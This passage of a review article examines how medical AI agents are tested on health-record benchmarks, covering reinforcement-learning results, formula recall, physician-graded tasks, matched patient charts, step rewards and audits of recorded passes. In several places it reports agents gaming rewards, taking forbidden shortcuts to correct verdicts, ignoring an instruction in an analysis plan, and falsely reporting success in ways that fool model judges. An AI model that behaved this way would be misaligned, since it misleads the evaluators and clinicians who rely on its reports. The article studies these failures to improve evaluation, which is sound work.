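Mantravadi and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 401 of the repaired tasks and kept 107 for testing. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning on examples from a program that encoded the clinical rules, and 354 of those examples passed the grader. The other copy learned only by trial and error, using GRPO with the combined reward. Each model attempted every test task four times.

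| Model | Average pass rate | Original types | New types | Passed at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.6% | 4.8% | 28.0% | 21.4% |
| GRPO | 18.2% | 7.7% | 32.1% | 23.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.1% | 18.0% | 49.2% | 44.9% |

The GRPO model no longer collapsed into inaction, but it gained only 1.6 points, or about 7 more passes in 428 attempts. Most of the gain came from one type of task, averaging a patient's blood glucose, where it passed 7 of 24 attempts, up from 2. Mantravadi and colleagues explain that the model learned to search for "GLU", the code these records use for glucose. Changes on the other task types were mostly a single attempt, so they could be due to chance.

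The flu vaccine results suggest that the model didn't learn restraint either. It passed 85.7% of attempts, or six out of seven, both before and after GRPO. The test set has seven of these tasks, and given the mix of patients, probably one of the seven was already up to date on the vaccine. A model that ordered the vaccine for everyone would then get the same score.

### Do missing codes and zero ability explain the gap?

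Supervised fine-tuning beat GRPO by 15.9 points, and Mantravadi and colleagues attribute the whole gap to two barriers. First, the untrained model never passed ten of the task types, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce. Second, three types require an exact code for a drug or service. An agent that guesses a wrong code can't learn from the reward which code is right, whereas the examples used in supervised fine-tuning contain the code.

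Both barriers are plausible, but the results don't show that they explain the whole gap. The supervised model's scores on each type of task would show most directly where its extra passes came from, but Mantravadi and colleagues give scores by type only for the untrained and GRPO models.

The available totals don't show whether zero ability is the main cause of the gap. If it were, the gap should be larger on the original tasks, which include eight of the ten types that the untrained model never passed. The gap is instead 10.3 points on the original types and 17.1 on the new ones. But the untrained model also scored zero or close to it on three of the new types, which make up about a third of the new test tasks. If the supervised model solved half of those tasks, they could account for the 17 points.

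A stronger objection comes from the reward. Partial credit was supposed to give GRPO something to learn from even when every attempt fails. During training, an average of 19.5% of groups had the same reward for every attempt. The ten types make up about half of the tasks, so rewards must have varied within most of their groups. The model was therefore getting a training signal from these types, though perhaps one that encouraged orders of roughly the right kind without leading to a pass.

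Some of the zeros probably come from the tools or from how the grader reads their output, rather than from the model's lack of ability. Mantravadi and colleagues tried to create training examples by running GPT-5.5 with the same tools as Qwen3-8B, and it passed only about 16% of the training tasks. GPT-5.5 had passed 78.7% of the full set with the original software, in which agents write out their requests as text. With the new tools, this much stronger model did no better than an untrained 8B model.

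The evidence about codes is weaker still. One of the three task types is a referral to an orthopedic surgeon, which requires a code from SNOMED, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. Mantravadi and colleagues suggest that the leading models pass this task because they remember the code from their training data. But in an example that Jiang and colleagues show, the instructions supply the code, so a model only has to copy it. Qwen3-8B scored zero on these tasks before and after GRPO. Unless the repaired version removed the code from the instructions, the model must have failed for some reason other than not remembering it.

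The second type is the naloxone task. Mantravadi and colleagues write that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 0% on it and take this as support for their theory, but their table shows both models scoring 100% on 20 tasks. They also list the same required code for naloxone as for the orthopedic referral. Either the grader is wrong because it requires that code for naloxone, or their account of why the model failed is wrong.

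They also report that GRPO made the model worse at prescribing naloxone by overwriting codes it had partly learned. Its pass rate fell from 20.8% to 16.7%, or from 5 passes to 4 in 24 attempts. Two of the six test patients probably needed no naloxone, so the model could have earned all of those passes by taking no action for those two, without knowing any of the codes.

The third type, intravenous magnesium, has just two test tasks. The GRPO model passed 4 of 8 attempts and the untrained model passed 3, so the model could sometimes pass this type even without training.

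The two training methods also differed in ways unrelated to codes. The supervised model went through its examples three times, while the GRPO model went through the tasks once. The program that wrote the examples used the grader's method for searching records and its formula for calculating doses, so the supervised model could copy the whole procedure. Some gap is therefore expected between a small model that is shown the solution and one that has to find it.

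Mantravadi and colleagues propose supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO as the next experiment, an order that worked well for most models on EHR-RobustGym. That would be a sensible way to get a better agent, but it wouldn't test their explanation of the gap. A simpler experiment would test it by putting the three missing codes in the instructions, repeating the GRPO run, and checking whether the model starts to pass those tasks.

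## Does a high pass rate show clinical reasoning?

Even if the reference answer is right and the agent passed by doing the task, the score doesn't show whether the agent used clinical reasoning, because the task's writers may have done much of that reasoning themselves. In the MedAgentBench potassium task, for example, the instructions supply the dosing rule, so the agent doesn't have to work out why the potassium is low.

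Researchers can find out what a test measures by doing part of the agent's job for it and seeing how much the score rises.

### Giving the model the formula

Krohn-Grimberghe did this with MedCalc-Bench by adding the calculator's specification to the prompt, so the model no longer had to remember the formula. The specification gives the formula or scoring table, defines each input and lists the expected units.

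| Model | Questions | Ordinary prompt | Formula supplied | Formula and step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

Both are mid-range models that Krohn-Grimberghe chose mainly for their low cost. With the formula, they beat the best published result in the paper's survey. That result was 74%, from a model with special training, but it came from a different version of the questions.

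GLM-4.6V still failed 198 questions with the formula and guidance. GPT-5.2, which could also search the web and use tools, solved 140 of them. Adding these to the 902 that GLM-4.6V had solved gives an estimated upper limit of

$$\frac{902 + 140}{1{,}100} = 94.7\%$$

The estimate rises to 97.4% if it also includes 19 questions with faulty reference answers or grading and 10 ambiguous ones.

Krohn-Grimberghe uses these results to attribute about 30 points of the test's difficulty to remembering formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and only 3 to 5 to finding the right values. The paper concludes that MedCalc-Bench mostly measures precise arithmetic and memory for formulas, not clinical reasoning. Because doctors look formulas up, Krohn-Grimberghe recommends supplying the formulas and scoring the extracted values separately.

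### How much of the test is recall?

The main result is convincing because GLM-4.6V got 325 more questions right with the formula than without it. The division into three parts is much less reliable.

Both models had access to Python throughout, though the prompts didn't tell them to use it. Krohn-Grimberghe ran them through different software and suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes used Python even with the ordinary prompt, which could explain why it beat its successor, GLM-4.7, by 16 points with that prompt. If so, GLM-4.6V's 30-point gain came mostly from the formulas, because it was already using Python for some of the arithmetic. Part of GLM-4.7's gain of nearly 50 points could have come from better arithmetic if it used Python only once it had a formula to run.

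Besides the formula, the specification shows which version of a score the grader uses, which matters because several clinical scores have two. It also lists the values to look for, which makes the note easier to search. Some of the 30 points therefore measure familiarity with the test's conventions or the ability to read the note.

The upper limit assumes that GPT-5.2 would have solved all 902 questions that GLM-4.6V solved, but GPT-5.2 never attempted them. If it had failed 3% of them, the estimate would fall from 94.7% to about 92%.

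The bigger problem is with the low figure for finding values. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes the whole gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2 to arithmetic, although GLM-4.6V's remaining errors also included many wrong values. The 3 to 5 points for finding values are only the errors that GPT-5.2 still made. They show that a strong model is good at finding values, but every correct answer still depended on finding them.

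Choosing the right value can be clinical work. One note describes a 51-year-old man who weighs 49 kg. His creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. With the emergency value, the Cockcroft–Gault formula gives

$$\frac{(140 - 51) \times 49}{72 \times 2.0} = 30.3 \text{ mL/min}$$

GLM-4.7 used the outpatient value, which gives 60.6. A doctor who relied on that result in the emergency department could give twice the safe dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys. The formula also assumes a stable creatinine, so a careful doctor would distrust both results for a man whose creatinine had just doubled, but the question requires only the number.

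Arithmetic is easy for agents that run code, so a pass on these tasks mostly shows that the agent remembered the formula and read the note correctly. Reading the note is a useful clinical skill, but remembering a formula is weak evidence of ability when the agent could look it up.

### Written rules applied to a whole database

The same scores are harder to calculate from a hospital database than from a short note. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 tasks that involve calculating a clinical variable from the MIMIC-IV or eICU database. One such variable is the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. To calculate it, the agent has to know how the database records drugs that raise blood pressure, which oxygen readings belong together, and what to do when a measurement is missing.

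When the researchers gave agents built on GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 a written guide to each task, the average share of values that matched the reference rose by 13.6 percentage points. On eight of the tasks, they also tried a plain statement of the clinical rules, without details such as the database's item codes. The rules alone added 16.2 points, and the full guide added only 2.4 more, a difference that could be due to chance. On a set of ten tasks, a guide to the wrong task was no better than no guide.

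As on MedCalc-Bench, the agents' lack of the procedure explained much of their difficulty. But even with a guide that supplied it, only 25 of 280 runs passed every strict check, compared with 13 of 280 without one. Applying a score's rules correctly to a large, untidy database evidently takes a different ability from knowing them.

Ill and colleagues also warn that their scores measure agreement with public research code, "not clinical correctness". The reference code for SOFA, for instance, gives a missing organ measurement zero points, the same as a healthy organ.

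### Cases that doctors sent to specialists

Unlike any of these tests, *PhysicianBench* requires an agent to diagnose a patient or choose a treatment. Its 100 tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and writes back. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them.

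For each task, the agent works on a FHIR server that holds one patient's record, altered for privacy. It can search the record, place orders, make referrals and write a treatment plan. Tasks take 27 tool calls on average. Unlike in MedAgentBench, the agent's orders enter the record.

The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and three kinds of grader check them:

- A program looks on the server for the orders the agent should have placed, such as a statin in the right dose range.
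- For a value such as a stroke-risk score, a program calculates the answer from the record, and a language model finds the agent's answer in its written note for comparison.
- For reasoning and documentation, a language model judges the agent's work against a detailed rubric.

An agent passes only if it completes the whole task. The researchers tested 12 models in the first half of 2026, with three attempts per task. These are five of the results:

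| Model | Average pass rate | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 9.3% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.5's reasoning could have been right most of the time even though its pass rate was 46%. A task has 6.7 checkpoints on average. If an agent passed each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 46% of the tasks.

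The researchers sorted the failed checkpoints by type. Averaged over the models, 50.4% tested clinical reasoning, 18.8% tested actions such as orders, 18.4% tested documentation and 12.4% tested data retrieval. Reasoning may be the main bottleneck, as they conclude, but these shares depend on how many checkpoints of each type the tasks contain. If half of all checkpoints test reasoning, half of the failures would be reasoning failures even if agents were equally good at everything.

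GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed on actions, it was usually because they described the right order in their notes but never placed it.

Even these tasks leave out some of the job, because agents search the record with prepared tools instead of the screens that doctors use. HealthRex's *SimEHR* describes a simulated hospital screen that the same Stanford group is building, and argues that tests without one never measure whether an agent can find the right tab or notice a result that nobody flagged. Having to work through a screen may help explain why GPT-6.1 Terra did so badly on the PhysicianBench tasks in MedUIGym.

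### The right records and the wrong disease

An agent can find the right information and still misjudge the patient, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in one attempt. The task was to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol. In the primary form, the glands are damaged and usually also make too little aldosterone, a hormone that helps the body retain salt. In the secondary form, the glands lack a signal from the pituitary gland but still make aldosterone.

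The agent found a recent telephone note recording that the woman had secondary adrenal insufficiency, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. It called the note "very informative" but then wrote a plan for primary adrenal insufficiency, citing her high renin (a substance that often rises when aldosterone is low), her sodium and potassium levels, and her underactive thyroid. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone.

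The patient didn't need fludrocortisone, and it could have harmed her. Her aldosterone wasn't low. She had high blood pressure, which the drug can make worse, and she was taking valsartan, which can raise renin. All of this was in the results the agent had retrieved.

The agent also raised her hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day, within the 15–25 mg range given in the task. A grader that checked only this dose would have passed the plan. To catch the error, a grader has to check the agent's diagnosis.

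The researchers list a missing cardiology referral among the agent's other errors and call the referral urgent. But the plan recommended one only if the patient's blood pressure was still poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so it seems reasonable that the agent didn't order it immediately. Graders that judge clinical work can make debatable judgements too.

### Repeating a published eye study

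Research on patient data also depends on judgement, and code that runs normally can still contain mistakes. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat an analysis of 12 years of treatment for wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The sample is 7,802 patients in the abstract but 7,802 eyes in the methods section.

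Claude received the data but not the original paper or its code. In nine runs it proposed research questions, in nine it planned and ran its own analysis, and in nine it followed a detailed plan from the researchers. They evaluated five stages of the work:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 18 questions, with average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
| Planning the analysis | All nine plans chose the right main statistical methods |
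| Running the analysis | 17 of 18 runs finished, many with errors in the sample or the statistical model |
| Reporting the numbers | Nearly all reports matched the program's output |
| Interpreting the results | 8 of 17 summaries were fully satisfactory, and 2 had clinically important errors |

Most of the errors in the third stage produced no warning. When Claude wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 for one outcome, because the code excluded eyes exactly at a cut-off. Yet the median time to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years with either sample. A grader that compared only the median would have missed the mistake, and so would anyone who repeated the run and looked for agreement.

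The detailed plan corrected the sample in seven of the eight runs that finished. But in all eight, Claude included the number of injections in a statistical model, despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out and an explanation of why. In the original analysis, each extra five letters that an eye could read at the start was associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching good vision (a hazard ratio of 1.434). Four of the runs gave ratios between 1.22 and 1.26. The other four gave about 1.43, so comparing their ratios with the original would have suggested that the statistical model was correct.

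A comparison of outputs could also reject a sound result. Five of the runs with Claude's own plan reported a ratio of 1.075 for each single letter. This looks wrong next to 1.434, but over five letters it comes to

$$1.075^5 \approx 1.44$$

The most worrying run split the follow-up data into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. Its concordance, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by outcome, rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty model looked better than the original. The run also reversed the direction of one result, and Claude wrote that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. An eye specialist would have suspected an error in the analysis, but Claude treated the result as a finding.

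Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert should check the model's formula, the rules for including patients and the concordance before anyone reports the results. Even the original analysis's code didn't account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, and some of its variables broke an assumption of the statistical model. Claude didn't test that assumption in any of the original runs. When the researchers later asked for such checks explicitly, it ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

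The study used one agent and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so the error rates may not apply to other agents or datasets. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes.

### Misreading a question and miswriting a query

Agents can fail because they misunderstand the medicine or because they write bad code. To study how often each happens, Qiao and colleagues classified 3,814 failed attempts that Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4.1 made on EHR-Complex. They read more than 50 failures from each model to define the categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the rest, and people reviewed the unclear cases.

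These examples come from the three most common categories:

| Type of error | What the question asked | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The most common last care units during a second hospital stay | Counted only intensive care units |
| Wrong medical codes | How patients with ileus, a bowel that has stopped moving, came to be admitted | Searched only for the newer diagnosis codes, although it had also found older ones |
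| Faulty query logic | The diagnoses shared by the most patients who had a certain lab test | Counted table rows, so patients with repeated tests counted several times |

All three queries ran and returned plausible lists. A good programmer with no medical training could spot the third error, but spotting the first requires knowing what hospital staff mean by a care unit.

Misunderstandings were the largest category of failure for Kimi-K2.5, at 37.9%, while faulty logic was the largest for GPT-4.1, at 41.1%. Wrong codes came second for both. Kimi-K2.5 was the stronger model overall, so misunderstandings may make up a larger share of failures as models get better at coding, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

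The 37.9% overstates how often clinical reasoning failed, because the category includes ordinary misreading, such as choosing the wrong hospital stay. The categories also overlap. In another example, a question asked about patients who had any later admission, but the agent counted only admissions within 30 days, and its counts added up to 3 instead of 14. Hospitals often use that limit to measure readmissions, so the agent seems to have applied a real convention where it didn't belong.

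Qiao and colleagues say that scores on EHR-Complex should count as evidence of skill with databases, not of readiness for clinical use.

### Correct verdicts from poor investigations

*CliniCARE-Bench* removes most of the query writing by giving agents prepared tools to search a record. Agents must answer questions such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The benchmark has 750 cases based on 25 types of question. For each type, clinicians wrote a list of required steps and forbidden shortcuts, and a language model checks the agent's searches and report against that list.

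The 16 systems tested reached the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When the researchers counted only correct verdicts reached without a forbidden shortcut, the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a shortcut.

In one case, liver disease had made a patient confused. An infection of the fluid in the abdomen can trigger such an episode, but the record showed no test of the fluid, so the correct answer was that data were missing. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them answered that there was no infection.

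Only GPT-5.6 Sol got credit for pointing out that an important cause had not been investigated, but it still answered "no". Three other systems gave the correct verdict without meeting any of the criteria for a sound investigation. In this case, grading only the verdicts would have rewarded the systems that showed the least evidence of sound reasoning.

Applying the criteria seems to be a bigger difficulty than finding the evidence. Clinicians reviewed reports by the three systems that had produced the reference verdicts. Misapplied criteria accounted for 38% of the errors the clinicians noted in one sample and 53% in another, while missed evidence accounted for 24% in both. The systems misapplied criteria even though they had the full decision rules.

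The process scores also have weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped produce the reference verdicts, judged the investigations and finished first among the systems tested. Separately, a panel of five judges disagreed on 16% of the process criteria. Small differences in process scores between systems therefore mean little, but some errors are clear, such as claiming that a patient has no infection when nobody tested for one.

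### When is a correct output enough?

*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues for testing reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as final outputs, and results like these support that. But there is also a good argument that agents don't need clinical reasoning for many tasks, since much clinical work consists of finding information, calculating a score or following a protocol. A doctor who asks for patient 107's highest potassium result can interpret the number, so the agent has to find the right one but doesn't need to know what potassium does to the heart.

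Some evidence suggests that doctors want this kind of help. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the record system of a European university hospital. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, summarizing records, finding information and drafting notes made up more than 70% of the interactions. After the hospital made the assistant available to everyone, 1,028 people used it over five months. These figures show what doctors chose to ask an assistant, not what their work consists of. Summaries and notes also have no single correct output, so the match rule would cover only part of this use.

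Outputs are also easier to grade than reasoning. Two people can quickly agree on whether 5.8 is the highest result in a table, but they may disagree about whether an investigation was thorough. A fluent explanation can also be misleading, as Claude's account of the eye "paradox" was. If an agent gives the right number for thousands of varied patients, a hospital has good reason to use it for that job, whatever method it uses.

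The argument is strongest when a person has already decided what to look up or which rule to apply, and much weaker when the agent has to decide, as it did for the woman with adrenal insufficiency. GPT-6.1 Terra's uneven results in MedUIGym suggest that success at simple tasks doesn't guarantee success at tasks that require such decisions.

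## What can be added to execution, and what does each addition catch?

Researchers have proposed several additions to catch the many faults that a grader misses when it only compares outputs. As described earlier, physicians can recalculate disputed reference answers, a baseline agent that does nothing can expose tasks that need no work, and a grader can require evidence before it accepts an abstention. Researchers can also change the patient's chart, run the agent again, reward intermediate steps, check the agent's process, or audit passes after the test. These methods catch different faults, and some take far more resources than others.

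### Changing the patient's chart

The faulty potassium query passed earlier because the test data had no patient whose only high result came from an earlier stay. Matched charts are versions of one patient's record that differ in the evidence that should decide the answer. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built 7,200 charts from 225 synthetic patients. The question and the program that produces the reference answers stay the same within each matched set. The agent, which never sees that program, searches a chart with FHIR tools, labels a claim about the patient, and cites the records behind its label.

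Suppose the claim is that a patient received a vaccine during their most recent completed visit. The four versions of the chart are:

| Vaccination records from that visit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| One, marked "completed" | Supported |
| One, marked "not done" | Refuted |
| None | Insufficient evidence |
| One marked "completed" and one marked "not done" | Conflicting evidence |

An agent might ignore the status and answer "supported" whenever it finds a vaccination record, and "insufficient evidence" when it doesn't. It would get two of the four charts right. A test that used only the "supported" chart would miss the fault.

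Requiring the right answer on all four charts also makes guessing much less likely to succeed. If an agent has an independent 50% chance on each chart, its chance of passing all four is

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625, \quad \text{or } 6.25\%$$

But a wrong program applies the same faulty logic to every chart rather than guessing anew each time, so whether it passes depends on whether the charts expose that fault. A program that ignores the status will always fail at least one of the four charts, but one that searches every visit instead of only the most recent will pass them all if the patient has no vaccination records from other visits. Half of the charts in PatientFlowSynth include an extra, plausible record that doesn't change the correct answer but could expose some faults of this second kind.

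Cuturrufo and colleagues used the charts to test a short note in the agent's instructions. The note explained that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", so an agent that searches for visits marked "completed" finds none. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 3,600 tasks both with and without the note. For "strict success", the model had to give the right labels, cite the right records and, in most cases, show that its search had been complete.

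| Measure | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success, all 3,600 tasks | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| Correct label, 900 tasks with insufficient evidence | 49.2% | 29.3% |
| Strict success, the same 900 tasks | 18.6% | 24.6% |

The note helped overall, but with it the model recognized missing evidence less often. Many of the 226 labels that changed from right to wrong had probably been right by coincidence. Without the note, the model failed to find the visit in 239 of the 900 tasks, and an agent that can't find the visit is likely to report insufficient evidence, which is the correct answer on these charts. With the note, the model found the visit every time but often misinterpreted what it found there. Of the 226 labels, 170 were in tasks where the model found the visit only with the note. Where it found the visit both times, its accuracy barely changed.

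Cuturrufo and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it doesn't prove the cause, but the same pattern appeared in both models in a second study with new patients. The benefit varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra's strict success rose from 35.9% to 80.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change.

Some of the low scores reflect models' unfamiliarity with the benchmark's rules. In a test on altered records from 74 real patients, Luna correctly labelled 1 of 148 cases of missing evidence. When the researchers gave it the full rules for interpreting each status, it labelled all 148 correctly. The rules are mostly reasonable but open to dispute. One clinician agreed with the reference labels on 22 of 24 selected cases and another agreed on all 24, but an earlier audit recorded concerns about 11 of 20 cases.

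Matched charts take work to build and check. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into 192 sets, for example by changing the wording of the question on some charts. Rerunning the reference program on each chart separately caught none of these errors, because each chart still had a valid answer. Comparing the charts within each set caught all of them. The agents in this test didn't write code, but a grader could run a code-writing agent's finished program on all four charts with little extra work.

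### Running the agent again

Running a finished program again on the same data adds nothing, because it normally returns the same result. Repeating the agent's whole attempt can give a different result, since the model may write a different program. For an agent that passes $c$ of $n$ attempts at a question, the consistency measure introduced earlier is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

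On EHR-RobustGym, GPT-5.4 had a pass@4 of 82.4% and a pass^4 of 44.5%. Qiao and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.9% and 58.3% on the same measures. The two models had similar averages on single attempts, about 67% and 71% respectively, but Gemini was much more consistent.

GPT-5.4's failures were also concentrated in certain questions. With a 67% chance of solving each question, it would have solved 99% of them at least once and only 20% every time. Instead, it evidently solved some reliably and consistently failed others, with mixed results on about 38%.

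Repeated runs can help even without a reference answer. If four runs return three different potassium values for patient 107, the hospital knows to have someone check the record. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an agent can repeat the same mistake, as in the "last stay" example. Four runs cost about four times as much as one.

### Rewarding the steps

An outcome reward doesn't show which steps helped. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested whether rewarding useful steps leads to better behavior. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, on three simulated tasks: reviewing a prescription refill, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the dose of a blood thinner. The agent asks about one finding at a time and then commits to an action. It doesn't write code, but like an agent searching a database, it has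 to decide when it has enough information.

In the outcome-only version, the reward was the value of the final action minus 0.03 for each question. The other version added credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about how ill the patient was:

$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

Here $U$ is the value of the action, $n$ is the number of questions, and $H_t$ is the uncertainty (entropy) after question $t$. The researchers set the strength of the credit with $\lambda$. For example, suppose an emergency and a minor illness are equally likely, and the answer to a question makes the emergency 90% likely. The uncertainty falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the question receives a credit of about 0.07, which is more than its penalty of 0.03.

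The table shows the results for chest and abdominal pain. Murphy and Saenz trained each version three times with GRPO and left the extra credit out of the test scores. The last column gives the share of moderately ill patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score.

| Training | Average score | Questions per patient | Near-best attempt, moderate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
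| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Outcome reward plus credit for steps | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |

Outcome-only training raised the average score, but the agent asked fewer questions. The best possible strategy asks about 3.9 questions. For one patient with an abdominal emergency, the best strategy asked four questions and gave emergency treatment. The outcome-only agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without that treatment.

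The scoring helps to explain this shortcut. Treating that emergency correctly was worth 0.75 more than admitting the patient, but only 2 of the 60 test patients had emergencies. Asking every patient three more questions would deduct 0.09 from each patient's score, while the average gain would be 0.025 if only the emergencies benefited. The best strategy asks more questions only when the first answers are worrying, which is harder to learn than asking everyone fewer questions.

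Giving the agent credit for steps clearly helped in moderate cases, although it still asked too few questions. The gain in average score is less certain because the ranges from the three runs overlap. The test included only two emergencies, too few to show whether the method makes agents safer in them.

Too much credit instead made the agent ask too many questions. On the blood-thinner task, where the best strategy uses about 2.8 questions, the agent asked 1.2 with $\lambda = 0.03$, 2.7 with 0.1 and 4.1 with 0.2. Even with 0.1, its average score was slightly lower than with the outcome reward alone. Each of these results comes from one training run.

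Credit for steps also failed to preserve the refill model's habit of asking questions. The model had learned from examples to ask 2.8 questions on average, and further training cut this to 1.3 with the outcome reward alone and 1.6 with credit for steps. Average scores rose in both versions, but scores on the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.03 and 0.04.

The method is hard to use outside a simulator because calculating the credit requires knowing how likely each finding is at each level of illness. The results also depend on penalizing questions, which most graders for database agents don't do. Without that penalty, an agent has less reason to stop early.

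Training on final rewards can reduce the use of tools in other ways. Jeong (2026), in *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents*, trained agents in an environment with more than 3,600 tasks and 135 tools. Over time, the agents used fewer tools and wrote increasingly long single responses. Jeong attributes this to rewards that come only at the end of a task with many steps. Jeong's proposed remedy adds a signal at every turn from a slowly updated copy of the model that has information about the outcome. It gave the best results on 10 of 18 benchmarks and raised the average score by 3.9 percentage points over the model without reinforcement learning.

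That comparison doesn't show how much the extra signal adds to ordinary GRPO. Jeong's description of one trained model, hosted by FriendliAI, compares GRPO with and without the signal on two sets of exam questions. On MedQA, the untrained model scored 81.0%, GRPO 83.7%, and GRPO with the extra signal 84.0%. Jeong attributes most of the gain over the untrained model to fewer attempts ending without an answer, a share that fell from 9.3% to 1.2%. These results show little benefit from adding the signal to GRPO, though it may matter more on tasks that need many tool calls.

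Training with only a final reward doesn't always cause a collapse. Qwen3-14B improved greatly with PPO on EHR-RobustGym without any intermediate rewards, though supervised fine-tuning had given it a good start.

Other environments reward steps differently. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) adds up rewards for the right diagnosis, relevant examinations and fewer turns. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), which trains agents to work with medical images, rewards tool use only if the final answer is correct. This discourages pointless tool calls, but an agent that uses tools and is right by luck still earns the reward.

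### Checking the process

A process check examines how the agent reached its answer. A program can do this when the requirements are exact, as in PatientFlowSynth. With the note about finished visits, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right labels on 73.0% of tasks, but it also met the requirements for evidence and searching on only 51.3% of tasks. About 30% of its correct answers lacked something the benchmark required. Some of those searches may have been adequate, because the program doesn't combine results that an agent reads over several pages.

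Simple rules about the text of a response can catch simpler faults. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained models on multiple-choice medical questions and penalized two behaviors. One was giving the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, which the grader detected by comparing the text with phrases such as "the correct answer is". The other was writing too much before that section. They report less reward hacking and better-formatted reasoning. These rules are easy to run and inspect, but a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis would avoid both penalties.

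Judging the reasoning itself usually requires another language model as the judge, and the available accuracy figures are modest. In the earlier study of medical calculations, a model judge agreed with experts on only 78% of the values taken from patients' notes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which no judge scored above 0.65 at recognizing when an agent falsely reports success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper explains that confident language misleads the judges.

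It is rarely possible to measure a process check against the truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, managed it by leaving medicine for a much simpler problem. They used sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. With only 124,416 possible situations, they could calculate exactly which facts determined each decision. They then took pairs of explanations and measured how often different checks preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half an error:

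| What the check looks at | Preferred the worse explanation |
|---|---|
| Only whether the decision is right | 50.4% |
| Whether the cited facts are enough to justify the decision | 20.8% |
| Exactly which facts matter, with 5% random reading errors | 4.3% |

The first result is no better than chance, as expected, because the check does not examine the explanation. The second check does not penalize irrelevant facts, so it can rank an explanation that cites every fact above one that cites only the relevant ones.

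Training showed the same difference. A 4-billion-parameter model's explanations scored 0.73 out of 1 at the start. They reached an average of 0.87 over two runs with the exact check, but ended at 0.71 in a run that rewarded only the decision. In that run, 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal because every attempt already had the right decision. Process checks can also be gamed when they are used as rewards.

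An exact check like this isn't possible for most clinical reasoning, because nobody can list every fact that should influence a diagnosis. A hospital that uses a model as a judge should therefore have clinicians review a sample of its verdicts, including some that accept the agent's work.

### Auditing recorded passes

Researchers can also re-examine a pass after the test is over. Sediqin and colleagues propose four checks:

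1. Run the benchmark's grader again on the saved output, to see whether it still passes.
2. Trace the values in the answer to see whether they came from a program's output, from the data, or from the agent's own typing.
3. Compare the agent's final report with the result of the new grading.
4. Run the agent five times, to see whether the result changes.

They applied these checks to two benchmarks outside medicine. Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. Five models took each benchmark. One pass can fail several checks, so the failures in the table add up to more than the number of rejected passes.

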